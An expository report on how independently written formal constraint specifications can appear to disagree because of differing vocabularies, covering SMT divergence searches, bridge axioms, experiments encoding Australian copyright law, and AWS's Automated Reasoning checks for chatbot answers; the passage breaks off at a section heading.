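# False disagreement between independently written constraint specifications that use different vocabularies

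## How two specifications can appear to disagree

A specification is a written set of rules that sorts a system's possible actions and outcomes into required, permitted and forbidden. Organisations often have two specifications for one system. For example, a compliance team writes rules for what an AI assistant may send outside the company, and the engineers who deploy the assistant write their own version. Eventually someone needs to know whether the two are equivalent. If both are in a formal language, a program can search for a situation in which one specification forbids an action that the other allows. This is called a divergence search, and any situation it returns is a counterexample, which is evidence that the two specifications differ.

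Two authors rarely pick the same words. If one writes "confidential" and the other writes "personal data or trade secrets", a program that treats these as unrelated terms will return counterexamples even if both authors had the same limits in mind. An encoding artifact is a difference like this one, which comes from how the authors wrote the rules down. A substantive disagreement is a difference that remains after someone has matched the terms correctly and ruled out impossible situations.

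A specification's vocabulary (logicians say signature) is its set of predicates, variables and types. A predicate is a term that is true or false of a situation, such as "the message is confidential". Formalization, the translation of ordinary-language rules into a formal language, always involves choosing a vocabulary. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of automatic formalization, argues that a formula has a definite meaning only relative to three things: the signature, a "labelling" that gives each symbol its intended meaning in plain language, and a background theory of facts taken for granted. Its example is the sentence that cube A is to the left of tetrahedron B, written $Cube(A) \wedge Tet(B) \wedge LeftOf(A,B)$. Renaming the predicates to $P_1$, $P_2$ and $R$ would keep a reader from guessing what the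 formula is about, but it wouldn't change the formula's logic or affect the search.

### The solver test

The usual tool for a divergence search is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that checks whether logical formulas about numbers, strings and other data can all be true together. The solver returns SAT if some interpretation makes all the formulas true and UNSAT if none does (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026, *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*). To check whether two formulas are equivalent, one asks the solver for an interpretation on which they differ. UNSAT certifies that they are equivalent, while SAT means that they differ, and the solver can supply the interpretation as a counterexample. In practice, the solver sometimes returns "unknown", which leaves open whether the formulas are equivalent.

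Let $F_A$ be the condition under which specification A forbids an action, and $F_B$ the condition under which specification B forbids it. The test asks whether the following can be true:

$$M \wedge \Gamma \wedge (F_A \oplus F_B)$$

The sign $\oplus$ means "exactly one of the two". $M$ is the mapping, a set of bridge axioms, which are statements that relate the terms of the two vocabularies. $\Gamma$ holds the background axioms, facts about the world or the system that both authors assume but that affect the search only if someone states them. If the answer is UNSAT, the two verdicts are the same in every situation that $M$ and $\Gamma$ allow.

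Adding a statement to $M$ or $\Gamma$ can only exclude situations. A longer mapping can therefore remove counterexamples but cannot create them, and enough added statements can make any disagreement disappear. If the statements contradict each other, no situation is left and the solver returns UNSAT regardless of the specifications. Running the solver first on $M \wedge \Gamma$ alone detects such a contradiction.

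Vehlken, Zeume and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Explaining (Non-)Equivalence of First-Order Logic Formulas*, ran this test on a large scale with background axioms and no mapping. Their data came from university logic courses, where students translated English statements into formulas over a given vocabulary and the system compared each attempt with an instructor's solution. Eleven of the fourteen exercise scenarios included a background theory. The paper also describes splitting the test into two queries, one for situations that only the solution allows and one for situations that only the student's formula allows, to show students whether their attempt is too restrictive or too permissive. The same split is useful for specifications because a situation that only A forbids usually calls for a different repair from one that only B forbids.

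The theorem prover Vampire settled all 125,970 pairs of formulas within the 20-second time limit, and all but 26 within 120 milliseconds. Equivalence in first-order logic (the logic of "every" and "some") is undecidable in general, so success was not guaranteed. The students' formulas were single statements, and a complete policy would be longer. Still, the result suggests that the solver needs little time when the vocabulary is fixed, and that the hard part of comparing separately written specifications is getting $M$ and $\Gamma$ right.

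### An example: may the assistant send this message?

Specification A forbids an AI assistant to send a message when the recipient is external (*ext*), the content is confidential (*conf*) and nobody has approved it (*not appr*). Specification B forbids sending when the recipient is external, the message contains personal data (*pii*) or a trade secret (*secret*), and there is no sign-off (*not signoff*). In symbols:

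$$F_A = ext \wedge conf \wedge \neg appr \qquad F_B = ext \wedge (pii \vee secret) \wedge \neg signoff$$

Only *ext* occurs in both. There are six terms in all, each true or false, which makes $2^6 = 64$ combinations.

Without a mapping between the two vocabularies, all 64 combinations of terms are possible. In the 32 where *ext* is false, neither specification forbids anything. In the other 32, whether A forbids a message depends only on *conf* and *appr*, and it does so in one of their four combinations. Whether B forbids a message depends on *pii*, *secret* and *signoff*, and it does so in three of their eight. The two groups share no terms, so every combination from one occurs with every combination from the other. Only A forbids in $1 \times 5 = 5$ cases and only B forbids in $3 \times 3 = 9$, which gives 14 counterexamples. One of them is an external message containing trade secrets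 for which *appr* is true and *signoff* is false, which is impossible if approval and sign-off are the same event.

The bridge axiom *appr = signoff* halves the number of combinations to 32 and leaves four counterexamples. Adding a second axiom, *conf = (pii or secret)*, halves the combinations again to 16. A's condition then matches B's word for word, so no counterexamples remain. We call these two axioms together the broad mapping.

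A different reader might take "confidential" in A to mean only trade secrets, and write *conf = secret* in place of the longer equation. This narrow mapping also leaves 16 combinations. One of them is a counterexample, because B forbids an external message with personal data, no trade secret and no sign-off, while A allows it.

| Statements in the mapping | Combinations left | Only A forbids | Only B forbids |
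|---|---|---|---|
| none | 64 | 5 | 9 |
| *appr = signoff* | 32 | 1 | 3 |
| *appr = signoff*, *conf = (pii or secret)* | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| *appr = signoff*, *conf = secret* | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| *appr = signoff*, *secret* implies *conf* | 24 | 1 | 1 |

Logic alone cannot determine which mapping is right, because both are consistent with both specifications and nothing in A's formula favours one reading of *conf* over the other. The evidence has to come from a definition in A's text, messages that A's author has already classified, or the author in person. (The section on theories that differ only in their words discusses how far logic can narrow the choice.) If A's author meant trade secrets only, the broad mapping is over-eager, meaning that it treats terms with different meanings as the same. It then hides a real gap, through which a customer's medical details could leave the company without anybody's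 approval. If the author meant personal data too, the one counterexample under the narrow mapping is an artifact.

A mapping need not consist of equations. The last row of the table uses only the assumption that trade secrets are confidential, for a reader who is unsure about everything else. Two counterexamples remain, which can be put to A's author as questions. Does a message with personal data count as confidential? Does anything count as confidential that is neither personal data nor a trade secret? This weaker mapping seems a better starting point than either equation, at least while the author is available to answer.

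Background axioms also change these counts. Suppose the assistant has no access to personal data, and everyone involved knows this. Adding *not pii* to $\Gamma$ leaves eight combinations under the narrow mapping and removes its one counterexample. It also makes the broad and narrow mappings equivalent, so for this assistant the argument over the word "confidential" makes no practical difference.

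The number of counterexamples is a poor measure of how serious a disagreement is, because it depends on how finely a vocabulary divides situations. If B's author had split personal data into health data and financial data, but each specification still forbade the same messages as before, the search without a mapping would cover 128 combinations and return 30 counterexamples instead of 14.

### Where false differences come from

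*Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with nearly the same structure. It takes the sentence "Every country located in EU is an EU country" and two acceptable formalizations of it. One has separate predicates *Country* and *InEU*, and the other has a single predicate *CountryInEU*. A widely used similarity score pairs predicates one to one, so it pairs *InEU* with *CountryInEU* and gives *Country* a dummy partner. The two formulas then differ in one of the truth table's eight columns, where *CountryInEU* is true and both *Country* and *EUCountry* are false. This case is impossible, because a country in the EU is a country. The bridge axiom *CountryInEU = (Country and InEU)* rules it out and removes the difference, but one-to-one matching cannot express that axiom.

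Researchers who merge databases and ontologies (formal descriptions of the concepts in a domain) have catalogued such mismatches for decades. In 1997 Visser, Jones and colleagues sorted them into conceptualisation mismatches, where two groups divide the domain into different concepts, and explication mismatches, where they express the same concepts differently. The list in Noy (2004), *Semantic Integration*, includes different terms for one concept, one term for different concepts, and different levels of granularity. For specifications, five sources of false difference matter most.

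- Different names: the authors use two words for one thing, as with *appr* and *signoff*.
- Different granularity: one vocabulary has a single term where the other has several, as with *conf* against *pii* and *secret*.
- Different units: one author caps a payment at 10,000 dollars and the other caps it at 1,000,000 cents, and a search that treats both amounts as the same number returns everything between the two figures as a counterexample.
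- One term with two meanings: A forbids messages to "external" recipients, meaning people who are not employees, B forbids messages to "external" recipients who are not employees, meaning by "external" anybody outside the team, and the search returns an external employee, whom B lets the assistant write to and who cannot exist in A's sense of the word.
- Missing background axioms: the search returns a situation that both authors would have dismissed as impossible, such as an object that is a cube and a tetrahedron at once.

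Differences in granularity are the hardest of these to repair, because a coarse vocabulary can lack the terms a translation needs. The survey by Brunello and colleagues gives three formalizations of "Every student passed some exam". One treats passing as a relation between a student and an exam. Another has only the predicate *PassedSomeExam*, which is true or false of a student. The third introduces grades and classifies some of them as sufficient. All three are correct, but *PassedSomeExam* cannot express a rule about a particular exam, and only the third vocabulary can express a rule about grades. A bridge axiom can define the coarse term using the finer ones, but it cannot recover the missing detail from the coarse term.

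*Quizzing the Translation* (Suo and Emami, 2026) measures how often vocabularies diverge when language models write the translations. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B translated 150 sentences from an expert-written logic dataset, each choosing its own predicates. Between 71 and 78% of the translations used predicates that diverged from the expert's, and automatic alignment resolved 59 to 65% of the symbols. When GPT-4.1 received the expert's vocabulary, every predicate matched. The paper's scoring method uses a theorem prover to test what each translation implies. Correct translations in a divergent vocabulary received a raw score of only 0.29, not far above the average of 0.20 for translations with major errors. Because the raw score does little to separate differences in wording from mistakes, the method also flags such cases and abstains from judging them.

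Matching terms by spelling helps, but according to the same survey it fails when the same concept has different names or distinct concepts share one. The matcher in *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) is deliberately cautious. It pairs predicates one to one, and only when they differ only in spelling or word form, as *saw* and *see* do. In the message example, it would leave *conf*, *pii* and *secret* unmatched. That is sensible for a tool that may abstain when in doubt, but someone comparing two policies still needs an answer. Brunello and colleagues advise avoiding the matching problem by giving every translator the same signature with its intended meanings spelled out, but this doesn't help with specifications that already exist.

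Two specifications can appear to disagree even when they share a vocabulary. Amrollahi and colleagues had language models formalize rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, translate the result back into English, and formalize that English again, always with a fixed vocabulary for each body of law. An SMT solver then compared the two formal versions. When the vocabulary lacked a predicate that a rule needed, the two formalizations sometimes used different substitutes. One of the researchers, without seeing the solver's verdicts, read 11 rules whose two versions differed and judged the original formalization faithful in eight of them and wrong in a detail in the other three. In most of these cases, then, the difference the solver reported did not indicate a fault in the original formalization, though the sample is small and some of the differences must have arisen in the translation back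 into English rather than in the choice of terms.

Some counterexamples remain even when the mapping between vocabularies is exact. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, build pairs of formal languages as sets of abbreviations over one base language. Every formula expands into the base language, so the relation between the two vocabularies is known exactly. One programming task asked whether the second of two words, or any rotation of it, occurs inside the first, but did not cover the case where the second word is empty. For an example with an empty second word, eight of ten generated specifications in one language required the answer "false", while all ten in the other required "true". The disagreement came from the ambiguous task description, not from a missing bridge axiom, and only the description's author could settle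 it. A later section gives a procedure for telling such cases apart from artifacts.

### False agreement

The opposite error is false agreement, where the search finds no counterexample even though the authors meant different things. The over-eager mapping in the message example can cause this. So can a shared word, which is easier to overlook because nobody wrote a bridge axiom for it. The count of 64 combinations is based on *ext* meaning the same thing in both specifications. Suppose A's author meant "outside the company" and B's author meant "outside the project team". Under the broad mapping, the search still finds no counterexample, but the two authors disagree about every unapproved confidential message to a colleague in another department.

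False agreement can also arise with a correct mapping if both formalizations contain the same mistake. Amrollahi and colleagues note that their check passes when both formalizations omit the same condition from the rule. In an example from Dai and colleagues, the task was to return the largest position in a list at which an element is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. Of 30 specifications generated by one model, five were correct and eight contained the same error, allowing −1 even where such a position existed. Among all pairs of these specifications, 28 agree on that error and 10 agree on the right answer.

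People usually notice a false difference because someone has to read the counterexample and may well see that it is absurd. False agreement produces no counterexample to check, so a report of no differences is only as reliable as the mapping between the vocabularies. Anyone who publishes such a report should also publish the bridge axioms, including the unwritten ones that equate terms merely because they have the same name.

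## Three legally trained coders encode the same copyright law

The message example has six terms, and the differences in wording between its two rules are invented. A statute needs dozens of terms, and the people who encode it choose them one at a time while trying to follow the text. *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023) measured how far such choices diverge. Three legally trained coders turned sections of the Australian Copyright Act 1968 into executable rules, working for one week without contact with each other and for a second week after agreeing on a list of terms.

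All three coders were research assistants who had already worked together on encoding Australian legislation. They used the same source text, rule language and coding conventions, which is more than two teams writing limits for an AI system would normally share. In week 1, each had up to 7.5 hours to encode sections 40, 41, 41A and 42. These exceptions let people use a work without the owner's permission for research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting. They worked in separate files and could ask questions only of the researcher running the experiment.

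Week 2 began with a compulsory two-hour online meeting in which the three coders drafted a common list of terms. They could consult the list afterwards but not edit it. Each then worked alone again, this time on sections 31, 32 and 36, which cover what copyright in an original work consists of, which works have it and what infringes it. The researchers switched sections mainly to keep the coders from becoming too familiar with the text. Agreeing on terms makes the encodings less independent of each other, a drawback that a later section examines.

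### The rule language

The participants wrote in Turnip, a language for rules with exceptions. They mostly used atoms, statements that are either true or false, such as `computerProgram`. An atom is a predicate in the sense used here, and a coder's list of atoms is a vocabulary. A rule's conditions go to the left of the arrow `=>` and its conclusions go to the right. `&`, `|` and `~` mean "and", "or" and "not". A letter in square brackets turns an atom into an obligation `[O]`, a permission `[P]`, a prohibition `[F]` or an exemption `[E]`.

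Turnip's ordinary rules are defeasible, so a rule's conclusion holds unless an applicable rule for the opposite conclusion blocks it. The coder settles such a conflict by giving one rule priority with `>>`. If neither rule has priority, the program that runs the rules draws no conclusion. A coder can also write the same norm in more than one way. For example, `[F]A` (it is forbidden to do A) is equivalent to `[O]~A` (it is obligatory not to do A).

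### How similar were the encodings?

The researchers compared the files pair by pair with the Sørensen–Dice coefficient. If one coder's file contains the set of atoms $X$ and another's the set $Y$, their similarity is the number of shared atoms divided by the average size of the two sets:

$$\frac{2\,|X \cap Y|}{|X| + |Y|}$$

Identical sets score 100% and sets with nothing in common score 0%. In week 1, participant 1 wrote 60 atoms and participant 2 wrote 47. Their score after cleaning was 56.07%, which corresponds to 30 shared atoms, because $(2 \times 30)/(60 + 47) = 0.5607$. The researchers calculated rule similarity in the same way.

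Two atoms counted as shared only if their text matched, so the researchers repeated the comparison after cleaning the files by hand. They standardised capitalisation, removed words such as "the" and "a", put verbs into the present tense and, where they could, repaired rules that did not run. The averages over the three pairs were as follows.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms, as submitted | 4.27% | 57.64% |
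| Atoms, after cleaning | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as submitted | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after cleaning | 16.85% | 38.72% |

Without an agreed list, three colleagues encoding the same four sections had almost no atoms in common as submitted. Cleaning up spelling and grammar raised the week 1 figure by 35 percentage points, but most of the difference remained. The 1.01% for rules in week 2 comes from a single pair with a score of 3.03%, or about one shared rule.

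The published totals are inconsistent with some of these figures. For week 2, they list 62 atoms for participant 1 and 26 for participant 2. Sets of those sizes cannot score above 59%, even if the larger contains all of the smaller, but the reported score for the pair after cleaning is 85.71%. The percentages may include atoms from the agreed list that the totals leave out, in which case some of the week 2 agreement was automatic. The week 2 atom figures therefore deserve more caution than the others.

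### Equivalent rules that do not match

Rules that mean the same thing can still get a low score. Witt and colleagues give the example "if A or B, then C", which one coder may write as a single rule, `A | B => C`, and another as two rules, `A => C` and `B => C`. Read as ordinary logic, both versions rule out the same cases, those in which C is false and at least one of A and B is true. A string comparison finds no rule in common and returns 0%. It also returns 0% for `A => C` and `A => ~C`, which reach opposite conclusions whenever A is true.

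A high similarity score can also mislead. Suppose two files each contain a hundred statements and differ only in which of two conflicting rules has priority. Their similarity is 99%, yet they produce opposite verdicts in every case where both rules apply and no other rule intervenes.

Another pair of encodings in the paper concerns an exception. Section 31(1)(c) gives the copyright owner an exclusive right over the commercial rental of certain works in sound recordings, and the literary works it covers do not include computer programs. With shorter names, participant 1's encoding was one rule:

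`work & ~program => rentalRight`

Participant 2 wrote a general rule, an exception and a priority:

`general: work => rentalRight`

`exception: program => ~rentalRight`

`exception >> general`

Witt and colleagues call both versions technically sound and participant 1's the more straightforward. However, the two are not fully interchangeable. Turnip implements defeasible deontic logic, whose proof conditions Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025) set out in *Explainability by design*. In this logic, a rule applies only if the facts and the other rules establish all its conditions, including the negative ones. Participant 1's rule therefore needs a positive finding that the work is not a program, while participant 2's general rule does not. Participant 2's exception stays inactive until someone establishes that the work is a program.

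| Facts supplied about the work | Participant 1 | Participant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| It is a program | no conclusion | no right |
| It is not a program | right | right |
| Neither | no conclusion | right |

If "no conclusion" counts as "no right", the two versions agree in the first two rows and disagree in the third. The solver test described earlier would not detect this disagreement, because it makes every term either true or false and so excludes cases where the answer is missing. Such cases are common in practice. If nobody has classified a message, an AI assistant with the rule "send if the message is not confidential" will hold it back, while one with the rule "send unless the message is confidential" will send it. A divergence search can detect this difference only if it has separate terms for "known to be confidential" and "known not to be confidential".

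### One atom against eight

Witt and colleagues name differences in granularity as one reason for the low similarity in week 1. For section 40, participant 1 used the single atom `purposeOf.researchOrStudy`, while participant 3 used eight atoms. Two of the eight concern the work's purpose, one for a course of study and the other for a course of research. The other six concern whether the person who produced it was lecturing, teaching, or connected with the course, with separate atoms for study and research. To connect the two vocabularies, the researchers propose a rule that if any of the eight atoms is true, participant 1's atom is also true. In this report's terms, the rule is a one-directional bridge axiom.

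The text of section 40 on AustLII, an online database of Australian law, does not support this rule. Subsection (1) exempts a fair dealing with a work "for the purpose of research or study", which means the purpose of the person who copies or otherwise uses the work. Subsection (1A) adds an exemption for external students on approved courses, but it does not cover lecture notes. Subsection (1B) defines lecture notes as a literary work produced for the purpose of a course by a person lecturing or teaching in or in connection with that course. Participant 3's eight atoms all begin with `work.produced` and closely follow this definition. They describe how a work came into being, whereas participant 1's atom describes what somebody later does with it.

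`purposeOf.researchOrStudy` probably refers to the purpose of the dealing, not the purpose of the work. The name is ambiguous, but participant 1's description of a similar atom for news reporting refers to whether "a dealing" has that purpose, and subsection (1) supports the same reading. The rule therefore merges two different conditions. Four situations show the effect.

| Situation | Is the dealing for research or study? | Is any of the eight atoms true? |
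|---|---|---|
| A student copies a chapter of a novel for an essay | yes | no |
| A student copies a lecturer's notes to revise | yes | yes |
| A shop copies a lecturer's notes to sell | no | yes |
| A shop copies a chapter of a novel to sell | no | no |

In the third situation, the rule implies that the shop is copying for research or study. Other parts of section 40 can turn this mistake into a wrong verdict. Under subsection (5), reproducing a single chapter of a published edition of at least ten pages "for the purpose of research or study" automatically counts as fair. If the lecturer's notes are such an edition and the encoding uses the same atom throughout, it wrongly allows the shop to copy and sell a chapter. The encoding has then widened this exemption with a definition that the Act uses to narrow a different one.

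In the first situation, the rule has no effect. If the eight atoms were the only evidence about purpose, the student would lose an exemption that the Act grants. But the paper prints only some of the 106 atoms that participant 3 wrote in week 1, and the others may have covered the purpose of the dealing.

The third situation is more serious for a divergence search. If the rule is used as a bridge axiom, it excludes every case in which the work is a set of lecture notes and the dealing has some other purpose. The search could not return the shop case even if two encodings disagreed about it. This over-eager mapping is easy to miss because the names on both sides contain "study" and "research".

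The rule would also be too broad as a definition of lecture notes. Subsection (1B) requires both that the work was for the course and that a person lecturing or teaching produced it, but the rule is met by either one. A faithful definition would join the two purpose atoms with "or", the six authorship atoms with "or", and the two groups with "and". A suitable bridge axiom for participant 1's atom would equate it with "the dealing is for research, or the dealing is for study". This axiom needs two new atoms about the dealing, because none of participant 3's eight atoms can replace them.

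Witt and colleagues prefer to start with fine atoms, such as separate ones for research and study, because coders can combine them later. They also note that the court considered research and study separately in *De Garis v Neville Jeffress Pidler* (1990). The Act defines neither word, and according to the University of Tasmania's *Fair dealing for research or study*, case law suggests that both have their dictionary meanings. Separate atoms help a coder record which meaning a case satisfies, but they don't change the verdict under subsection (1), which treats the two purposes alike. Jason Morris, a legal-encoding specialist, argues in *ICAIL 2021*, a blog post on an early presentation of the experiment, that the right granularity depends on the questions an encoding has to answer and that finer atoms can add work without benefit. His view seems right for comparing specifications too, but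 neither author of a pair can know in advance which distinctions the other will draw.

### A difference that no mapping removes

At least one mismatch in the experiment was a difference in meaning as well as wording. Section 40(2) lists matters "to which regard shall be had" in deciding whether a dealing is fair. Participants 2 and 3 encoded considering these matters as an obligation. Participant 1 left out the obligation operator `[O]`, so the rule concludes that the decision-maker does consider them, not that the decision-maker must. If a decision-maker ignores the effect on the market, only the other two encodings can register a breach.

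The encodings printed in the paper also differ in content. Of the five matters the Act lists, only participant 2's rule includes the last, which is the amount copied when someone copies only part of a work. Participant 1's rule omits the obligation operator `[O]`, and only participant 1 could say whether they read "shall" differently or forgot it. Participant 3 splits "purpose and character" into two atoms. A bridge axiom can repair that difference in granularity, but it can't supply a missing condition or obligation.

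### Did agreeing on terms help?

The participants spent the meeting agreeing on atoms, and their atoms evidently became more alike. The meeting's effect on the rules is harder to judge because, as Morris points out, rule similarity may have risen only because rules are made of atoms. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a typical rule contains three atoms, two rules match only if all three atoms do, and each atom matches independently. The cleaned atom scores would then predict that rule similarity rose from about 6% in week 1 to 61% in week 2. The measured similarity rose less, from 17% to 39%. The better match between atoms could therefore account for the whole increase, even if the participants came no closer in how they combined atoms into rules.

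Three participants form only three pairs, and each person belongs to two of them. The provisions also changed between the weeks, and sections 31, 32 and 36 may be easier to encode alike than the exceptions in week 1. Witt and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not generalise to other coders and that the atoms and rules from the two weeks are not directly comparable.

The experiment did not systematically test whether the encodings give the same verdicts, which is its most important limit for a divergence search. The researchers ran some preliminary tests against selected case law, but the similarity scores measure only textual similarity. According to Morris, the results leave open whether the participants "wrote different code" or "wrote code that behaves differently".

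Such a test needs cases with known answers, and people disagree about who can supply them. Witt and colleagues stress that only courts can conclusively interpret an Australian statute. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) adds that some jurisdictions cannot have a true gold standard. Morris replies that courts merely resolve disagreements about meaning, and that the researchers could have chosen one reading, told the participants how the rules should behave under it, and tested the results. This proposal suits AI specifications well, because the person who wrote a specification can usually say which verdict a case should receive.

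### Later attempts to coordinate coders

*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) tried a different remedy on the same Act. Eight law students in Dhaka, in two groups of four, learned to form atoms from five patterns instead of taking them from a common list. One pattern, subject–predicate–object, turns "copyright subsists in the work" into `Copyright_Subsist_Work`. The two groups' atoms were 88.9% similar and their rules 86.7% similar when the researchers monitored the work, compared with 46.83% and 18.05% when the groups worked on their own.

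The researchers then matched by hand the atoms and rules that differed in form but had the same meaning. For instance, one sentence could yield either `First_Publication_TookPlace_Australia` or `Work_First_Published_Australia`. After this, 58.22% of atoms and 37.5% of rules in the independent work matched. Some of the remaining mismatches arose because students misunderstood the Act.

The paper reports a clear improvement over the earlier experiment, but it compares its matching by meaning to Witt and colleagues' cleaning of names and structure, which is a weaker operation. Both experiments are also confounded, because the coders had help with sections 31, 32 and 36 but not with sections 40 to 42. Neither can separate the effect of the help from that of the provisions.

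Cristani and colleagues had fourteen people, some of them without legal training, encode seven Italian legal texts. They list differing terms as a risk of working in teams, and note that a single coder can also use two words for one thing. Their remedies are a glossary with synonyms and antonyms, written guidelines, and repeated tests on scenarios until the number of errors is acceptable. One guideline sets a convention for granularity by keeping an adjective with its noun, so "divorced spouse" becomes one atom. The coders made errors in about 6% of the scenarios.

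That figure is weak evidence about separately written vocabularies, because the people who encoded a scenario could look up the atoms in the encoded law. The researchers expect more errors without such coordination. People who share a glossary can also still disagree about the law. In a homicide scenario, one participant argued that years of abuse by the victim amounted to provocation and should count in the killer's favour.

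### Comparing verdicts

In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested the behaviour of advice tools that fifteen teams built from one provision of the US Bankruptcy Code, which lists debts that bankruptcy does not cancel. They ran each tool on invented debtors with different combinations of debts from fraud, family support and student loans. Only two tools gave correct and complete advice on all three kinds of debt. One came from the six teams with a legal expert and the other from the nine teams without. The samples are small, but they give no sign that having a legal expert is enough to prevent such errors.

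Comparing the tools would not have caught some of the mistakes. Several teams thought that anyone who had paid child support was ineligible for bankruptcy, so their tools did not ask these users about other debts. Vocabulary also caused mistakes. Student loans can be cancelled if repaying them would cause "undue hardship", but two teams took their definition of that phrase from disability law, where it concerns employers.

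*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) comes closest to the comparison that the copyright experiment lacked. Nine language models each formalized ten provisions of EU law as trees of conditions, with no common vocabulary. One of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, also matched the conditions across the trees. A solver then found every combination of shared conditions on which two trees gave different verdicts.

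Vernie and Grabmair deal with granularity by looking for the most detailed conditions that both trees contain and treating each as a single true-or-false variable. If one tree splits such a condition further, the comparison ignores the parts. Applied to section 40, the method could treat "research or study" as one variable, however each coder had divided it. This would avoid false differences over the finer atoms but miss any mistakes in them.

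The results show that this can be misleading when two trees share little. Vernie and Grabmair calculate a pair's coverage, which is roughly the share of the two trees that the comparison takes in. Of the pairs with coverage below 0.2, 97% came out as equivalent, because there was hardly anything to compare. They therefore kept only the 304 of 360 pairs with coverage of at least 0.4, and about half of these were equivalent. Among the remaining pairs, coverage had almost no relation to the number of disagreements (a rank correlation of 0.09). This is better evidence that similar structure does not imply similar verdicts than the copyright experiment offers, but it still depends on the model's matching, which the researchers could check for consistency but not for correctness.

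Some of the disagreements were about the law. Eight of the models' formalizations split evenly on whether the EU's AI Act prohibits a system that infers race from faces for police use. Four treated law enforcement as an exception in its own right, and the other four also required that the data had been lawfully acquired. The European Commission and the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch disagree about the same clause. In another disagreement, over unfair contract terms, one model required both of two conditions when either was enough.

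In the contract case, two of the models also contained the same error. Both used a rule about one way a term can fail to be individually negotiated as if it were the full definition. Finding a shared error requires an outside source of correct answers, which is rare in this field. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds that researchers usually check encoded law against a government's own code, a calculator or answers written by experts, rather than independent records of how real cases turned out.

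## Amazon's policy checker and its overlapping variables

Even a single program can produce clashing vocabularies for one policy if it formalizes the text passage by passage, as the Amazon Web Services (AWS) service Automated Reasoning checks does. Companies use the service to test a chatbot's answers against a written policy, for example to check an airline assistant's claim that a passenger can have a refund. AWS opened it to all customers in August 2025, and its developers describe how it works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues).

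The service has to match terms at two points, although it doesn't compare two complete specifications. When it formalizes a policy, it merges the variables from separate passages, which is much like merging the vocabularies of two authors. When it checks an answer, it runs a small divergence search, in which several language models translate the answer into the merged vocabulary and a solver looks for differences between the translations.

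### Formalizing a policy in pieces

An and colleagues use a park's admission policy as their example. Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get a 40% discount, and anyone with a discount pays a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the final fee with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar of value, but using credits caps the discount at 25%. A 10% tax applies to the amount the visitor actually spends.

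The service turns such a text into a policy model of variables, their types and rules. Each variable has a plain-language description. The rules are written in SMT-LIB, a standard input language for SMT solvers that puts operators first, so the low-season price becomes `(=> isLowSeason (= admissionFee (* 0.75 baseFee)))`.

To build the model, the service first splits the document into passages. A language model picks out the statements in each passage that it can formalize, and writes variables and rules for them. It can see the variables it has already declared in the same passage, which helps it avoid duplicates there. Duplicates across passages are left to the next step, which computes a text embedding for each variable. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with related meanings tend to get similar lists. The usual measure of how close two embeddings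 $u$ and $v$ are is their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The service groups variables with similar embeddings into clusters and replaces each cluster with a single variable. If two variables have the same name but are in different clusters, it renames them. Finally, it rewrites the rules with the merged variables and drops exact duplicates.

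Each merge has the same effect as a bridge axiom that equates two terms. The renaming step protects against one word with two meanings, such as "external" in the message example, because variables are not merged just for sharing a name. Checking by hand is difficult because there are so many variables. A 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables, which form about 1.9 million pairs.

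### Translating an answer three times

To check an answer, the service asks several language models to translate the question and answer into premises and conclusions, using only the policy model's variables. "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" has the premise that `totalAdmissionFund` is at least 50 and the conclusion `isEntryAllowed`. Each pair of a premise $P$ and a conclusion $C$ then gets a confidence score:

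$$\text{confidence} = \frac{\text{number of translations } T \text{ with } T \models (P \Rightarrow C) \text{ and } T \not\models \neg P}{\text{number of translations}}$$

The sign $\models$ means "entails". A translation supports the pair if it entails that $P$ implies $C$ and does not entail that $P$ is false. Without the second condition, a translation that contradicted $P$ would count as support for any conclusion, because a false premise implies everything.

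Suppose a senior with $35.40 asks about a visit in the low season, and the chatbot answers that this is not enough. All three models write the premise that the visitor is a senior, it is low season and the fund is 35.4. Two of them write the conclusion that the visitor may not enter, while the third drops the "not". No translation contradicts the premise, so the first conclusion has a confidence of 2/3 and the second has 1/3. By default, the service requires 3/3, so neither translation passes and the result is TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS.

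With a threshold of 2/3, the solver would check the majority's translation against the policy and find that the chatbot's answer does not follow, because the visit costs $35.75 without credits but only $35.34 for a visitor who buys $15 worth of credits. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both overlooked this when An and colleagues asked them to judge the answer directly. However, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a translation below the threshold adds its own ambiguous finding, and the worst finding determines the overall result. One model that translates the answer differently can therefore still make the overall result ambiguous.

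The same documentation describes confidence as the share of models whose translations are "semantically equivalent", which is stricter than the paper's rule. For example, an employee says they work full-time and have been with the company for 18 months, and a chatbot tells them they can take parental leave. Two models include both facts in the premise, and the third leaves out "full-time". If we read each translation as "the premise implies the conclusion", the third translation is stronger because it also covers part-time employees. It therefore supports the other two. Their confidence is 3/3 under the paper's rule and 2/3 under equivalence, while the third translation's confidence is 1/3 under both.

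As printed in the paper, the confidence rule compares the translations without using the policy's rules, so $M$ and $\Gamma$ are both empty in the notation of the solver test. Even if the policy had a bridge axiom equating two variables, the service could still report a disagreement when one translation uses the first variable and another uses the second. Avoiding this requires merging the variables or giving them clearer descriptions.

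### What the service returns when translators disagree

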